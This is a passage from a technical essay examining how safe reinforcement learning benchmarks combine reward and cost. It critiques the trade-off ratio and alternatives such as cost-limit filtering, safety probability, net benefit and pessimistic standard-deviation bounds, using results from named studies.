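SafeQIL stays first, but SAC-GAIL and ICRL swap places when either version of PPO is the baseline. PPO has a higher cost than SAC, so both algorithms show a larger cost reduction against it. SAC-GAIL's ratio rises more because it gave up less reward.

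The effect is larger on SafetyCarPush2. PPO with setting 2 had a reward of 0.44 and a cost of 316.50, while SAC-GAIL had a higher reward (0.76) and a lower cost (87.97). SAC-GAIL's ratio therefore goes from 1.30, the best on the task, to −0.99, the worst. ICRL with setting 2 then has the highest ratio, with a reward of 0.00. The next table shows which algorithm has the highest valid ratio on each task.

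| Baseline | SafetyPointGoal1 | SafetyPointCircle2 | SafetyCarButton1 | SafetyCarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | SafeQIL, 0.38 | VICRL, 1.78 | SAC-GAIL, 0.68 | SAC-GAIL, 1.30 |
| PPO, setting 2 | SafeQIL, 0.56 | VICRL, 2.50 | SAC-GAIL, 0.80 | ICRL (setting 2), 0.36 |
| PPO, setting 7 | SafeQIL, 0.50 | SafeQIL, 5.49 | SAC-GAIL, 0.78 | SafeQIL, 0.41 |

Changing the baseline changes the leader on two of the four tasks. On SafetyCarPush2, each baseline gives a different leader, even though the five algorithms' scores stay the same.

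Comparing each algorithm with the method it extends would show the effect of its safety component. But ratios measured from different baselines cannot rank the resulting agents, because they describe lines that start at different points. Using one baseline for every algorithm makes a ranking possible, but the ratios then mix the effect of the safety component with the difference between SAC and PPO.

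Other measures have this problem too. On the racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming compared their method with two versions of PPO-Lagrangian. Catastrophes occurred in 8.0 per cent of episodes with their method, 2.5 per cent with the version that had matching training settings, and 18.3 per cent with the other version. Whether their method looked better therefore depended on which version it was compared with, and the matching version had only two seeds. Because no car completed a stage in any of these runs, Tetteh and Fleming regard the comparison as uninformative about safety.

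### Cautious and lenient settings

Most safety algorithms have a setting that controls how cautious they are, often the cost limit itself. The first reductions in cost usually lower reward only slightly, because the robot can avoid the worst hazards with small detours. Each later reduction lowers reward more. When this happens, the ratio falls as the algorithm becomes more cautious.

Take an invented baseline with a reward of 30 and a cost of 100, and one algorithm trained at three settings:

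| Setting | Reward | Cost | ΔC | ΔR | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 29.9 | 95 | 5% | 0.33% | 15 |
| Moderate | 27 | 50 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Strict | 24 | 25 | 75% | 20% | 3.75 |

The setting that leaves almost all the cost in place gets the best score. This is because ρ equals R_B/C_B divided by the average reward lost per unit of cost removed, so if removing each further unit loses more reward than removing the one before, that average keeps rising and ρ keeps falling.

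This pattern is hard to avoid for an algorithm that performs as well as it can. If each further reduction in cost instead gave up less reward than the last, an operator could alternate between a lenient and a strict agent and get a higher average reward than any single agent trained for the cost in between. The best results available at each average cost therefore never follow that opposite pattern.

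Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to all three. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained, so at least over this range, reward fell faster as the limit tightened.

A small loss of reward can lower the ratio even when the cost also falls. On Point Goal at level 1, PPO had a reward of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4, while PPOLag with a cost limit of 25 had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPOLag's ratio is 12.0, and it lost about 0.03 points of reward for each unit of cost removed. If a stricter version brought the cost down to 15, losing another 0.3 points of reward, less than 1 per cent, would be enough to lower the ratio.

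PPOSauté is a more extreme example from the same task. Its budget discount setting largely determines whether it obeys the constraint. At 0.99 it had a reward of 34.6 and a cost of 93.6, less than 7 per cent below PPO's cost. At 0.999 it had a reward of −0.6 and a cost of 0.2, which is close to idling. The ratios are 1.24 and 0.98 respectively, so the less safe setting ranks higher.

Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem, because algorithms with the same cost limit can end up with very different costs. On Point Goal at level 2, PPOLag ended with a cost of 7.3 and PPOPID with a cost of 25.3, although both had a limit of 25. Their ratios of 2.09 and 5.05 may reflect a real difference in quality, or only that PPOLag ended far below the limit. We can't tell which from one setting per algorithm.

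### The missing cost limit

The formula doesn't include a cost limit, so a high ratio does not mean that an agent is safe enough to use. With the common limit of 25, VICRL on SafetyPointCircle2 is the only one of the 20 combinations of algorithm and task in the study by Papadopoulos and Vouros that would pass. SafeQIL has the best ratio on SafetyPointGoal1, but its cost there is 34.22.

The ratio can rank an unsafe agent above a safe one. In one task used by Tomilin and colleagues, a simulated humanoid must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. At level 1, CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and cutting cost, had a reward of 2,824 and a cost of 29.0, while PPOLag had a reward of 2,443 and a cost of 12.0. CRPO's ratio is higher, at 2.05 to PPOLag's 1.81, but only PPOLag met the cost limit of 25.

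The ratio can also be higher because an agent reduced cost further than necessary. In another humanoid task, where the robot must stay below a low ceiling, unconstrained PPO already met the cost limit of 25 at level 1, with a cost of 20.2 and a reward of 5,230. PPOPID reduced the cost to 7.6 and the reward to 3,717. PPOSauté had a cost of 17.3 and a reward of 4,848. PPOPID has the higher ratio, 2.16 against 1.96, but someone who only needed to meet the limit would choose PPO for its higher reward.

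### Replies in defence of the ratio

Papadopoulos and Vouros report reward and cost alongside the ratio, so a reader can see that a reward of 0.14 on SafetyCarButton1 is close to nothing. They also point out some failures, such as VICRL's collapse on that task. But in the same passage they credit SafeQIL with maintaining "a performing policy" there, although its reward is −3.81 and a car that never moved would earn about zero. Reporting both scores helps only if someone compares them with an idle agent's scores as well as with those of the other algorithms.

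A stronger defence is that the algorithms receive no cost signal, and learning what to avoid from recordings is much harder than learning it from such a signal. Ji and colleagues' results on SafetyPointGoal1 support this. The four algorithms that no other constrained algorithm dominates all receive the cost signal, and their ratios against PPO range from 1.15 to 2.01. A ratio of 0.38 may therefore be respectable for an algorithm without that information. This defence does not make the ratio a better measure, however, because an idle agent needs no cost information either. The coin toss needs cost information only to match a particular cost, and its ratio is 1 whatever the odds.

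The obvious repair is a minimum reward, below which an agent receives no ratio. It would certainly exclude idle agents, but the choice of minimum matters a great deal:

| Minimum reward | Ratios that remain, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 11 |
| 10 per cent of SAC's | 9 |
| 50 per cent of SAC's | 2 |

If an algorithm must earn at least 10 per cent of the baseline's reward, none qualifies on SafetyCarButton1. A 50 per cent threshold would also exclude the human demonstrator on SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyPointCircle2, who earned about 41 per cent of SAC's reward on each task without incurring any cost. Percentage thresholds also work badly in dense traffic, where the average rewards were −653 and −468. A parked car would easily exceed both if no other vehicle hit it.

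A minimum reward also does not exclude agents that are idle only some of the time. The coin-toss agent that matches SafeQIL's cost on SafetyPointGoal1 earns 19.1, or 70 per cent of SAC's reward, and keeps its ratio of 1. A minimum high enough to exclude it would also exclude every algorithm with a valid ratio on that task, since the highest reward among them was 7.17.

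## What other scores combine reward and cost?

Most benchmark studies combine reward and cost in ways other than the trade-off ratio, and the results can differ sharply. The table gives several scores for the eight trained agents that Papadopoulos and Vouros tested on SafetyPointGoal1.

| Score | Question | Best trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off ratio ρ | How much cost does the agent remove for each unit of reward it loses, starting from SAC? | SafeQIL, 0.38 |
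| Reward divided by cost | How much reward comes with each unit of cost? | SAC, 0.56 |
| Cost limit of 25, then reward | Which safe agent earns the most? | None; the lowest cost is 34.22 |
| Net benefit, w = 1 | Is the agent better than SAC if 1 per cent of cost matters as much as 1 per cent of reward? | SAC, 0 |
| Net benefit, w = 3 | The same, if cost matters three times as much | SafeQIL, 10 |
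| Safety probability | How often does a whole episode pass without any cost? | Unknown, because it requires results for single episodes |

### Successes per violation, reward per unit of cost

The simplest scores divide something good by something bad and need no baseline. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained robots with two policies, one that pursues the task and one that takes over when a violation looks likely. A violation, such as hitting a wall, ends the episode. They counted the successes S and violations V over the whole of training and computed

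$$\frac{S+1}{V+1},$$

where the added 1s prevent division by zero. A robot with 59 successes and 19 violations scores 60/20 = 3. By this measure their method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best one on six simulated tasks, and 3 times as efficient on a real robot arm. The score suits training on real hardware, where every accident during learning does damage.

A robot that never moves scores 1, which is higher than the 0.55 scored by a robot with 10 successes and 19 violations. When violations are rare, the score also depends on how long training lasts. A robot with no violations scores 10 after 9 successes and 100 after 99. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every algorithm to maximise this ratio, so the comparison is fair if the goal is a high ratio, but tuning for another goal might have led to different settings.

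Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide total reward by total cost, but only when neither algorithm dominates the other. Their method, TU-Recovery, also has a second policy that takes over in danger. Two variants, SL and GC, add a bonus for choosing actions like those of the second policy in risky places. For the final test on a navigation task, they switched the second policy off:

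| Agent | Reward | Cost | Reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 22.1 | 15.8 | 1.40 |
| TU-Recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 | 2.96 |
| TU-Recovery with SL bonus | 22.2 | 4.3 | 5.14 |
| TU-Recovery with GC bonus | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.90 |

All three versions of TU-Recovery dominate the unconstrained agent, so ρ would be negative for each and could not rank them. Reward divided by cost still gives a usable order, although that order is less stable during training. The SL version ranks first of the three by average reward divided by average cost, but last by maximum reward divided by maximum cost.

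If an agent has less reward and less cost than the baseline, its reward-to-cost ratio is higher than the baseline's exactly when ρ is above 1. On SafetyPointGoal1 no algorithm has a ρ above 1, so SAC has the highest reward-to-cost ratio, 27.47/49.15 = 0.56. SafeQIL is seventh of the eight agents with 0.15. It ranks behind VICRL and ICRL with setting 2, even though both have more cost than SAC.

Dividing reward by cost can produce misleading rankings when cost is close to zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested eleven algorithms on several tasks, including one in which a one-legged robot must hop forward below a speed limit. On that task, C-TRPO had a reward of 4.2 and a cost of 0.0000078, for a ratio of about 540,000. CUP had a reward of 1,400 and a cost of 0.43, for a ratio of about 3,300. Few people would prefer C-TRPO, which had 0.3 per cent of CUP's reward and reduced cost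 by less than half a unit.

Adding a constant to every agent's reward can also change the ranking under this score, which it cannot do under ρ. On SafetyPointGoal1, SAC-GAIL narrowly leads SafeQIL, 0.160 to 0.154. If every agent received an extra 10 points of reward per episode, SafeQIL would lead 0.45 to 0.38.

### Reward and cost as shares of a reference

Other studies keep two numbers but divide each by a reference value, so that results from different tasks are on a similar scale. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, use TRPO, an unconstrained predecessor of PPO:

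$$\bar R=\min\left(\frac{R_A}{R_{\text{TRPO}}},\,1\right),\qquad \bar C=\frac{C_A}{C_{\text{TRPO}}}.$$

With SAC in place of TRPO, SafeQIL's pair on SafetyPointGoal1 is 0.19 and 0.70. When the cap doesn't apply, the pair determines the trade-off ratio, ρ = (1 − C̄)/(1 − R̄). The pair can't be recovered from ρ alone, because ρ omits how far the agent moved from the baseline.

The cap of 1 hides some of the best results. On Point Goal at level 2, FOCOPS and P3O both earned more than twice the reward of unconstrained PPO, so both would score 1 with PPO as the reference. When there are negative rewards, Zhao and colleagues first shift all the values in the experiment above zero based on the lowest one, so including one very bad algorithm can change the scores of all the others.

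Ji and colleagues divide reward by PPO's reward without a cap, and cost by the limit of 25. A cost score above 1 means the agent broke the limit. On SafetyPointGoal1, CPO scores 0.78 for reward and 1.10 for cost, so it broke the limit. TRPO-Lag, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training, earned slightly less reward (0.72) but stayed within the limit (0.91).

Dividing by PPO's reward inflates scores wherever PPO learned badly, as on SafetyPointPush1, where an algorithm called RCPO has a reward score of 5.30. That task alone puts RCPO ahead of CPO in the average over all 20 navigation tasks in the study, 0.78 to 0.67. Without it, RCPO averages 0.55 and CPO 0.59.

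Ji and colleagues also use a single ratio to compare implementations of the same algorithm, dividing the average reward score over ten tasks by the average cost score. Their version of CPO gets 0.56, compared with 0.27 for OpenAI's older code. The average rewards are similar (0.50 and 0.46), so most of the gap comes from cost. But this ratio keeps rising as cost falls far below the limit, even though they otherwise treat lower cost as better only when cost is above the limit.

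### Cost limit first, reward second

If the cost limit is a real requirement, the natural procedure is to discard every agent that breaks it and rank the rest by reward. Tomilin and colleagues summarise their results this way. An algorithm wins a task if it has the highest reward among the algorithms with a cost below 25, and its safety percentage is the share of tasks on which its cost is below 25. With eight tasks at three levels each, there are 24 wins to share among eight algorithms. Five of them did as follows:

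| Algorithm | Wins | Tasks with cost below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% |
| PPO (unconstrained) | 2 | 12% |

P3O had the most wins but exceeded the cost limit on more than a quarter of the tasks. PPOLag almost always stayed within the limit but rarely earned the highest reward. PPO, which does not account for cost, won as often as PPOLag because a few tasks are safe enough for an agent that optimizes only reward.

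A win does not measure the margin, and a new competitor can take wins from an algorithm whose behaviour has not changed. Exceeding the cost limit also disqualifies an algorithm, no matter how small the excess. On Point Goal at level 2, the limit disqualifies both PPOPID, with a cost of 25.3, and PPO, with a cost of 97.3.

The same rule is standard in offline safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without any trial and error of its own. The usual benchmark there is Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL). Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give its formulas as

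$$\bar R=\frac{R_A-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad \bar C=\frac{C_A}{d},$$

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest episode rewards in the recorded data. An agent counts as safe if C̄ is at most 1. A reward score of 0 matches the worst recorded episode, and a score of 1 matches the best.

The rule sets no minimum for reward, so a useless agent can count as safe. On CarButton1, only two of the eight algorithms met the cost limit, and their reward scores were −0.02 and −0.01. The better of the two, FOCAL, is the study's own method. It ranks first on the task even though it earned less reward than the worst recorded episode. On a task with a four-legged robot, the algorithm CPQ counts as safe with zero cost and a reward score of −1.01.

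Whether an agent passes also depends on the cost limit. Keswani and colleagues use a limit of 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where many other studies use 25. On CarGoal1, an agent that only imitates the recorded data has a cost score of 1.54, or a cost of about 15, so it fails at a limit of 10 but would pass at 25.

Even with the limit fixed, the result can depend on when training stops. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) also checks the limit first and then compares rewards. On the PointGoal task, neither of its two algorithms met the cost limit of 25 after 1 million steps. After 3 million steps one of them did, with a reward of 18.1 ± 3.3 and a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. That cost is only 1.7 below the limit, a small margin compared with the uncertainty of 11.4, but it counts as a pass because the rule ignores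 the size of the margin.

### Episodes without any violation

Wagner and colleagues object to positive limits altogether when a violation would be a catastrophe, since no number of catastrophes is acceptable. They score single episodes instead. If R_i and C_i are the reward and cost of episode i, and N is the number of episodes, then

$$P_{\text{safe}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad R_{\text{safe}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0].$$

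Safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. Safe reward is the average reward over all episodes, counting the reward of any unsafe episode as zero.

An algorithm can do well on average cost and badly on these measures, or the reverse. On a swimming task, TRPO-Lag had an average cost of 6.3, far below the usual limit, but only 33 per cent of its episodes were free of violations. On the driving task Car Circle, CPPO-PID had an average cost of 27, which would fail a limit of 25, although 91 per cent of its episodes were free of violations. The remaining 9 per cent must have averaged a cost of about 300.

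The next table shows results for four of the eleven algorithms on Point Goal at level 2. SB-TRPO, the study's own method, must achieve a set fraction of the largest available cost reduction at each update, and can use any remaining freedom to raise reward. The study trained all the other algorithms with a cost limit of zero.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
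| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 0.86 |

SB-TRPO would meet a cost limit of 25, yet about a third of its episodes contain a violation. CUP earns the most reward but loses almost all of it when unsafe episodes count as zero.

The policy that tosses a coin between running SAC and leaving the robot parked would generally score poorly on safe reward. Parked episodes earn nothing, and a SAC episode that enters a hazard even once counts as zero. On SafetyPointGoal1, where SAC's average cost is about 49, few SAC episodes would probably count.

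But safe reward also has a problem with negative rewards. An unsafe episode counts as zero, which is better than a safe episode with negative reward. This is why CPO's safe reward of −1.3 is higher than its ordinary reward of −1.5, and CPO could raise it further by having more accidents. A robot that never moved would have a safe reward of 0 and a safety probability of 1, beating CPO on both measures. To avoid favouring such agents, Wagner and colleagues highlight the best safety probability only among methods with positive safe reward, and the best safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50 per cent. The second condition rules out FOCOPS in the table above.

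The safety probability also treats all violations alike. A robot that clips the edge of one hazard for a single step fails the episode, and so does one that spends 500 steps inside hazards. This is appropriate for collisions with people but too strict for tyre wear.

### Curves instead of single points

Every score so far measures an algorithm at one level of caution, whereas a trade-off curve shows how it performs at many. The researcher trains the algorithm repeatedly with different cost limits or penalty weights, and plots reward against cost or safety for each setting.

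Each SB-TRPO update must achieve a set fraction of the possible cost reduction, and Wagner and colleagues varied this fraction from 0.6 to 0.9. The results lie close to a straight line, with more safety and less reward as the fraction rises. Most competing algorithms fall below this line or have negative reward.

A second experiment in the same study shows that a ratio measured at one setting can make a difference in caution look like a difference between methods. SB-TRPO has two versions, which differ in how they estimate the value of an action. With the fraction at 0.75, the first version was safer and the second earned more reward. Raising the fraction to 0.8 for the second version made the two similar in both safety and reward.

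Curves can also show that an algorithm is hard to control. Thananjeyan and colleagues varied the penalty weight of three competing methods on a task where a robot must pull out a block without toppling others, running each setting ten times. The numbers of successes and violations changed considerably with the weight. Their own method kept violations fairly low over a range of values for its main safety setting.

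Comparing curves takes a lot of training, since five levels of caution with ten seeds each require 50 runs per algorithm and task. Two curves can also cross, and then the better algorithm depends on how cautious the user is, so there is no single ranking.

### A price for cost

The last score subtracts instead of dividing. Someone chooses a weight w, which is the percentage of reward they would give up to remove 1 per cent of the baseline's cost. The net benefit of an algorithm is then

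$$N=w\,\Delta C-\Delta R.$$

The baseline has ΔC = ΔR = 0, so its net benefit is zero. An algorithm is better than the baseline if N is positive. When ΔC and ΔR are both positive, dividing by ΔC gives

$$N>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w>\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta C}=\frac1\rho .$$

The inverse of the trade-off ratio is therefore the break-even rate for giving up reward to reduce cost. SafeQIL's ratio on SafetyPointGoal1 is 0.38, so it beats SAC only for someone willing to give up more than 2.66 per cent of the reward to remove 1 per cent of the cost. The table includes the human demonstrator and a stationary robot for comparison.

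| Agent | ΔC | ΔR | Break-even w | N at w = 1 | N at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 30.4 | 80.8 | 2.66 | −50 | 10 |
| ICRL, setting 7 | 12.9 | 101.8 | 7.88 | −89 | −63 |
| SAC-GAIL | 8.9 | 73.9 | 8.35 | −65 | −47 |
| ICRL, setting 2 | −27.4 | 15.5 | none | −43 | −98 |
| VICRL | −28.1 | 20.4 | none | −49 | −105 |
| Human demonstrator | 100 | 58.5 | 0.59 | 41 | 241 |
| Parked robot | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 200 |

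No special rule for invalid algorithms is necessary, because ICRL with setting 2 dominates VICRL and scores higher at any positive w. Agents that dominate the baseline are also ranked correctly. With PPO as the baseline and w = 1, FOCOPS scores 219 on Point Goal at level 2 and PPOPID scores 59, although PPOPID has the higher ρ.

Health economists use net benefit for the same reason. A cost-effectiveness ratio divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it produces. A negative ratio can mean that the treatment is cheaper and better, or more expensive and worse. Net benefit converts the extra health to money and subtracts the extra cost, so it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

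As w rises from zero, the valid algorithm with the highest ρ is the first to overtake the baseline in net benefit, but another algorithm may have a higher net benefit at larger weights. On SafetyCarPush2, SAC-GAIL overtakes SAC at w = 0.77, and SafeQIL overtakes SAC at w = 1.84. Above a weight of about 7.3, SafeQIL has a higher net benefit than SAC-GAIL because it removed more cost.

On SafetyPointGoal1, SAC beats every safety algorithm for any w below 1, and a parked robot beats them all for any w above 1, so SafeQIL is not the best choice at any w. On SafetyPointCircle2, VICRL beats both SAC and a parked robot for any w between 0.56 and about 32, so the choice among the three depends little on the exact w.

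Somebody has to choose w, and its meaning depends on the baseline because the score uses percentages. On SafetyPointGoal1, w = 1 makes a unit of cost equivalent to 0.56 points of reward with SAC as the baseline, and to 0.39 points with PPO under setting 2. Using a fixed weight k instead, in points of reward per unit of cost, gives the score R − kC, which ranks algorithms without a baseline.

This is the same penalty for collisions that Safety Gym's designers rejected as a training method. Using it to score trained agents requires only a judgement of how bad a unit of cost is, not a prediction of how the penalty will shape behaviour. A reader who is unsure how bad it is can check whether the ranking changes over a plausible range of penalties.

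## What do means hide, and what do pessimistic bounds add?

On SafetyCarButton1, SafeQIL has a cost of 70.11 ± 72.96 over three seeds. Like most of its alternatives, the trade-off ratio uses the mean but not the spread. Here the spread is larger than the mean, which shows that the three trained agents behaved very differently. Someone who trains the algorithm once could therefore get an agent whose cost is far from 70.11.

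### One bad agent out of three

Two agents with a cost of about 28 and a third with a cost of about 154 would produce these figures. Their mean is 70, and their deviations from it are −42, −42 and 84, so

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(-42)^2+(-42)^2+84^2}{3-1}}\approx 73.$$

These three costs are reconstructed, not published, but few other combinations are possible because costs cannot be negative. At the other extreme, the best agent has a cost of 0 and the others about 65 and 146. One agent must therefore have had a cost between 146 and 154, more than twice the reported mean, while the other two had costs of 65 or less.

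A similar check works for any result from three seeds. If σ is calculated with S − 1 in the denominator, the worst agent's cost is between 0.58 and 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. SAC-GAIL's cost on SafetyPointGoal1 is 44.80 ± 18.60, so its worst agent had a cost between 55.5 and 66.3. SAC-GAIL's mean cost is lower than SAC's mean of 49.15, but at least one of its three agents had a cost clearly above that mean.

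Some studies, such as *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), publish the result for every seed. *RLDiscover* used a language model to rewrite parts of standard reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that earned the most reward. Its tests involve no safety cost, but they show how much testing only three seeds can miss. In one task, MountainCar, a weak car has to climb out of a valley. Agents trained with one rewritten algorithm either reached the goal, with a reward of around −130, or failed, with a reward of exactly −200.

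A first test with three seeds gave this algorithm a mean of −178.6, because two agents failed. A later test with ten seeds gave −144.9, with two failures. If one agent in five fails, a test with three seeds will include at least two failures about 10 per cent of the time, and none about half the time. The same algorithm can therefore look nearly useless or perfectly reliable, depending on the seeds.

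A mean can also make a large improvement and a collapse look like a small gain. In another task, where a robot arm had to open a door, the original algorithm's three agents earned 1,652, 3,445 and 3,621, and the rewritten algorithm's earned 381, 4,437 and 4,482. The mean rose by 6.7 per cent, although two of the new agents did better than any of the old ones and the third barely learned the task.

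### The pessimistic ratio

Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that safety-critical uses depend on worst-case performance, so an unstable algorithm should get a lower score. They add one standard deviation to the mean cost and subtract one from the mean reward:

$$\tilde C=\mu_C+\sigma_C,\qquad \tilde R=\mu_R-\sigma_R.$$

These are the pessimistic bounds. The pessimistic ratio, which the authors label "Robust", puts them in place of the means:

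$$\Delta\tilde C=\frac{\tilde C_B-\tilde C_A}{\tilde C_B}\times100,\qquad \Delta\tilde R=\frac{\tilde R_B-\tilde R_A}{\tilde R_B}\times100,\qquad \tilde\rho=\frac{\Delta\tilde C}{\Delta\tilde R}.$$

As before, A is the algorithm and B the baseline. An algorithm is invalid if its pessimistic cost is above the baseline's. On SafetyCarButton1, the inputs are:

| Agent | Reward | Cost | Pessimistic reward | Pessimistic cost |
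|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 19.49 ± 3.50 | 299.27 ± 20.61 | 15.99 | 319.88 |
| SafeQIL | −3.81 ± 3.05 | 70.11 ± 72.96 | −6.86 | 143.07 |

$$\Delta\tilde C=\frac{319.88-143.07}{319.88}\times100=55.3\%,\qquad \Delta\tilde R=\frac{15.99-(-6.86)}{15.99}\times100=142.9\%,$$

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{55.3}{142.9}=0.39.$$

SafeQIL's ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.39, mainly because its cost drop shrinks from 76.6 to 55.3 per cent. That is still enough to put it ahead of SAC-GAIL.

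The pessimistic bounds do add information. On SafetyPointGoal1, SAC-GAIL's pessimistic cost is 63.40, compared with 51.36 for SAC, so SAC-GAIL is invalid under the pessimistic version. This warning is reasonable because at least one of SAC-GAIL's three agents had a higher cost than SAC's average. In the door task, the pessimistic reward falls from 2,016 with the original algorithm to 1,177 with the rewritten one, which reflects the agent that barely learned.

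The ratio combines a bad reward with a bad cost, however, and one agent may not have both. A cautious agent tends to have low reward and low cost, and a reckless one tends to have high reward and high cost. Take an invented baseline with a reward of 20 and a cost of 50 for every seed, and an algorithm whose three agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Reward | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 10 | 1.07 |
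| Second | 10 | 20 | 1.20 |
| Third | 15 | 30 | 1.60 |
| Pessimistic bounds | 5 | 30 | 0.53 |

The pessimistic ratio is half the lowest ratio of any single agent. It combines the first agent's low reward with the third agent's high cost, although training produced no agent with both. Computing a ratio for each seed and taking the lowest would avoid this, but it requires the results of every seed.

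### The baseline's own noise

The formula also adds the baseline's standard deviation to the baseline's cost. This makes the baseline look more dangerous, so a noisy baseline raises every algorithm's cost drop. Let v be the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean. Then

$$\Delta\tilde C=\left(1-\frac{\mu_C^A}{\mu_C^B}\cdot\frac{1+v_A}{1+v_B}\right)\times100.$$

A pessimistic bound reduces an algorithm's cost drop only if the algorithm's standard deviation is a larger percentage of its mean cost than the baseline's is. On SafetyCarPush2, this percentage is 12.0 for SAC-GAIL and 11.6 for the baseline, SAC, so SAC-GAIL's cost drop falls only from 64.1 to 64.0 per cent.

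If the baseline is noisy enough, the pessimistic ratio can even exceed the ordinary one. On SafetyPointCircle2, PPO with setting 2 had a cost of 250.40 ± 217.83 and a reward of 43.24 ± 12.01. If PPO replaced SAC as the baseline, SafeQIL's ordinary ratio would be 2.36 and its pessimistic ratio 3.47. SafeQIL would appear to give a better trade-off under pessimistic assumptions only because PPO's training was erratic.

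A more cautious approach would compare the algorithm's bad case with the baseline's good case. On SafetyPointGoal1, SafeQIL's pessimistic cost is 36.93, and SAC's mean cost minus one standard deviation is 46.94. The cost drop is then 21.3 per cent instead of 28.1 per cent. Treating reward the same way lowers the ratio from 0.32 to 0.24.

### What one standard deviation covers

If the costs of separately trained agents are normally distributed, 84 per cent of them lie below the mean plus one standard deviation. But the distribution may not be normal. MountainCar's rewards, for example, form one group around −130 and another at exactly −200.

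Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If X is the cost of a newly trained agent, μ and σ are the true mean and standard deviation, and k is any positive number, then

$$P(X\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

With k = 1, the right-hand side is one half, so the bound is guaranteed to cover only 50 per cent of agents. Actual failure rates can come close to this limit. Suppose 45 per cent of training runs end with a cost of 100 and the rest with a cost of zero. The mean is 45 and the standard deviation is 49.7, so the pessimistic cost is 94.7, and 45 per cent of the agents exceed it. To cover 95 per cent of agents, the bound must be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean if costs are normally distributed, but 4.36 to guarantee that coverage for any distribution.

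The bound may not cover all the agents used to compute it. With three seeds, the worst agent's cost exceeds the pessimistic cost whenever the middle agent's cost is closer to the best than to the worst. This must have happened to SafeQIL on SafetyCarButton1, where the pessimistic cost is 143.07 and the worst agent's cost was at least 146. If the published standard deviation was computed by dividing by S instead of S − 1, the worst agent's cost would be above 170, so the conclusion would still hold.

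All three results are known for one algorithm that Li and colleagues tested on CartPole, where the maximum reward is 500. Its agents earned 500, 500 and 353.6. The published result is 451.2 ± 69.0, and a single symmetric spread describes such results badly in both directions. Subtracting the standard deviation gives a pessimistic reward of 382.2, about 29 points more than the worst agent earned, and adding it gives 520, which no agent can reach.

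The bounds also don't cover bad episodes, because σ describes differences between agents, not between episodes. Papadopoulos and Vouros nevertheless call them worst-case estimates. VICRL's cost on SafetyPointCircle2 is 5.49 ± 0.81, which gives a pessimistic cost of 6.30. An average of 5.49 over 40 episodes could come from a small cost in every episode, or from 39 episodes with no cost and one with a cost of about 220. Even if all three agents had one such episode, σ could still be small.

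### How well three seeds measure the spread

The percentages above assume that the true mean and standard deviation are known, but three seeds give only rough estimates of both. Even if costs are normally distributed, a fourth agent has a 76 per cent chance, rather than 84, of staying below the bound computed from the first three. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a bound about 3.4 sample standard deviations above the sample mean.

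The estimate of σ is especially poor. If s is the standard deviation of three normally distributed results, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value is

$$0.52\,s\le\sigma\le6.3\,s.$$

The standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost on SafetyPointGoal1 is 2.71, but the interval for it runs from 1.4 to 17.0, so the cost may be much less stable than it looks. If the standard deviation were 17.0 and everything else stayed the same, SafeQIL's pessimistic cost would be about 51.3, compared with 51.36 for SAC, and the 28.1 per cent drop in cost would almost disappear.

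This affects comparisons because each algorithm's penalty depends on its own estimate. If two algorithms are equally stable, with normally distributed costs and three seeds each, the larger sample standard deviation will still be at least twice the smaller in 40 per cent of comparisons, and at least three times the smaller in 20 per cent. The small difference between SafeQIL's 72.96 and SAC-GAIL's 81.54 on SafetyCarButton1 is therefore no evidence that SafeQIL is more stable on that task.

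Larger differences in standard deviation can be stronger evidence that one algorithm is less stable than another. On SafetyPointGoal1, SAC-GAIL's standard deviation of 18.60 is almost seven times SafeQIL's. Two equally stable algorithms would differ by that much in only about 4 per cent of comparisons, although a reader who searches a table of results for the largest gaps should expect to find a few this large by chance.

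The penalty also depends on whether the formula for σ divides by S or S − 1. Li and colleagues divide by S. If the standard deviations for SafetyCarButton1 were computed with S − 1, switching to S would make them 18 per cent smaller and raise SafeQIL's pessimistic ratio from 0.39 to 0.43 without any change in the agents. A study that uses pessimistic bounds should therefore state which divisor it uses.

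### How an improvement can worsen the bound

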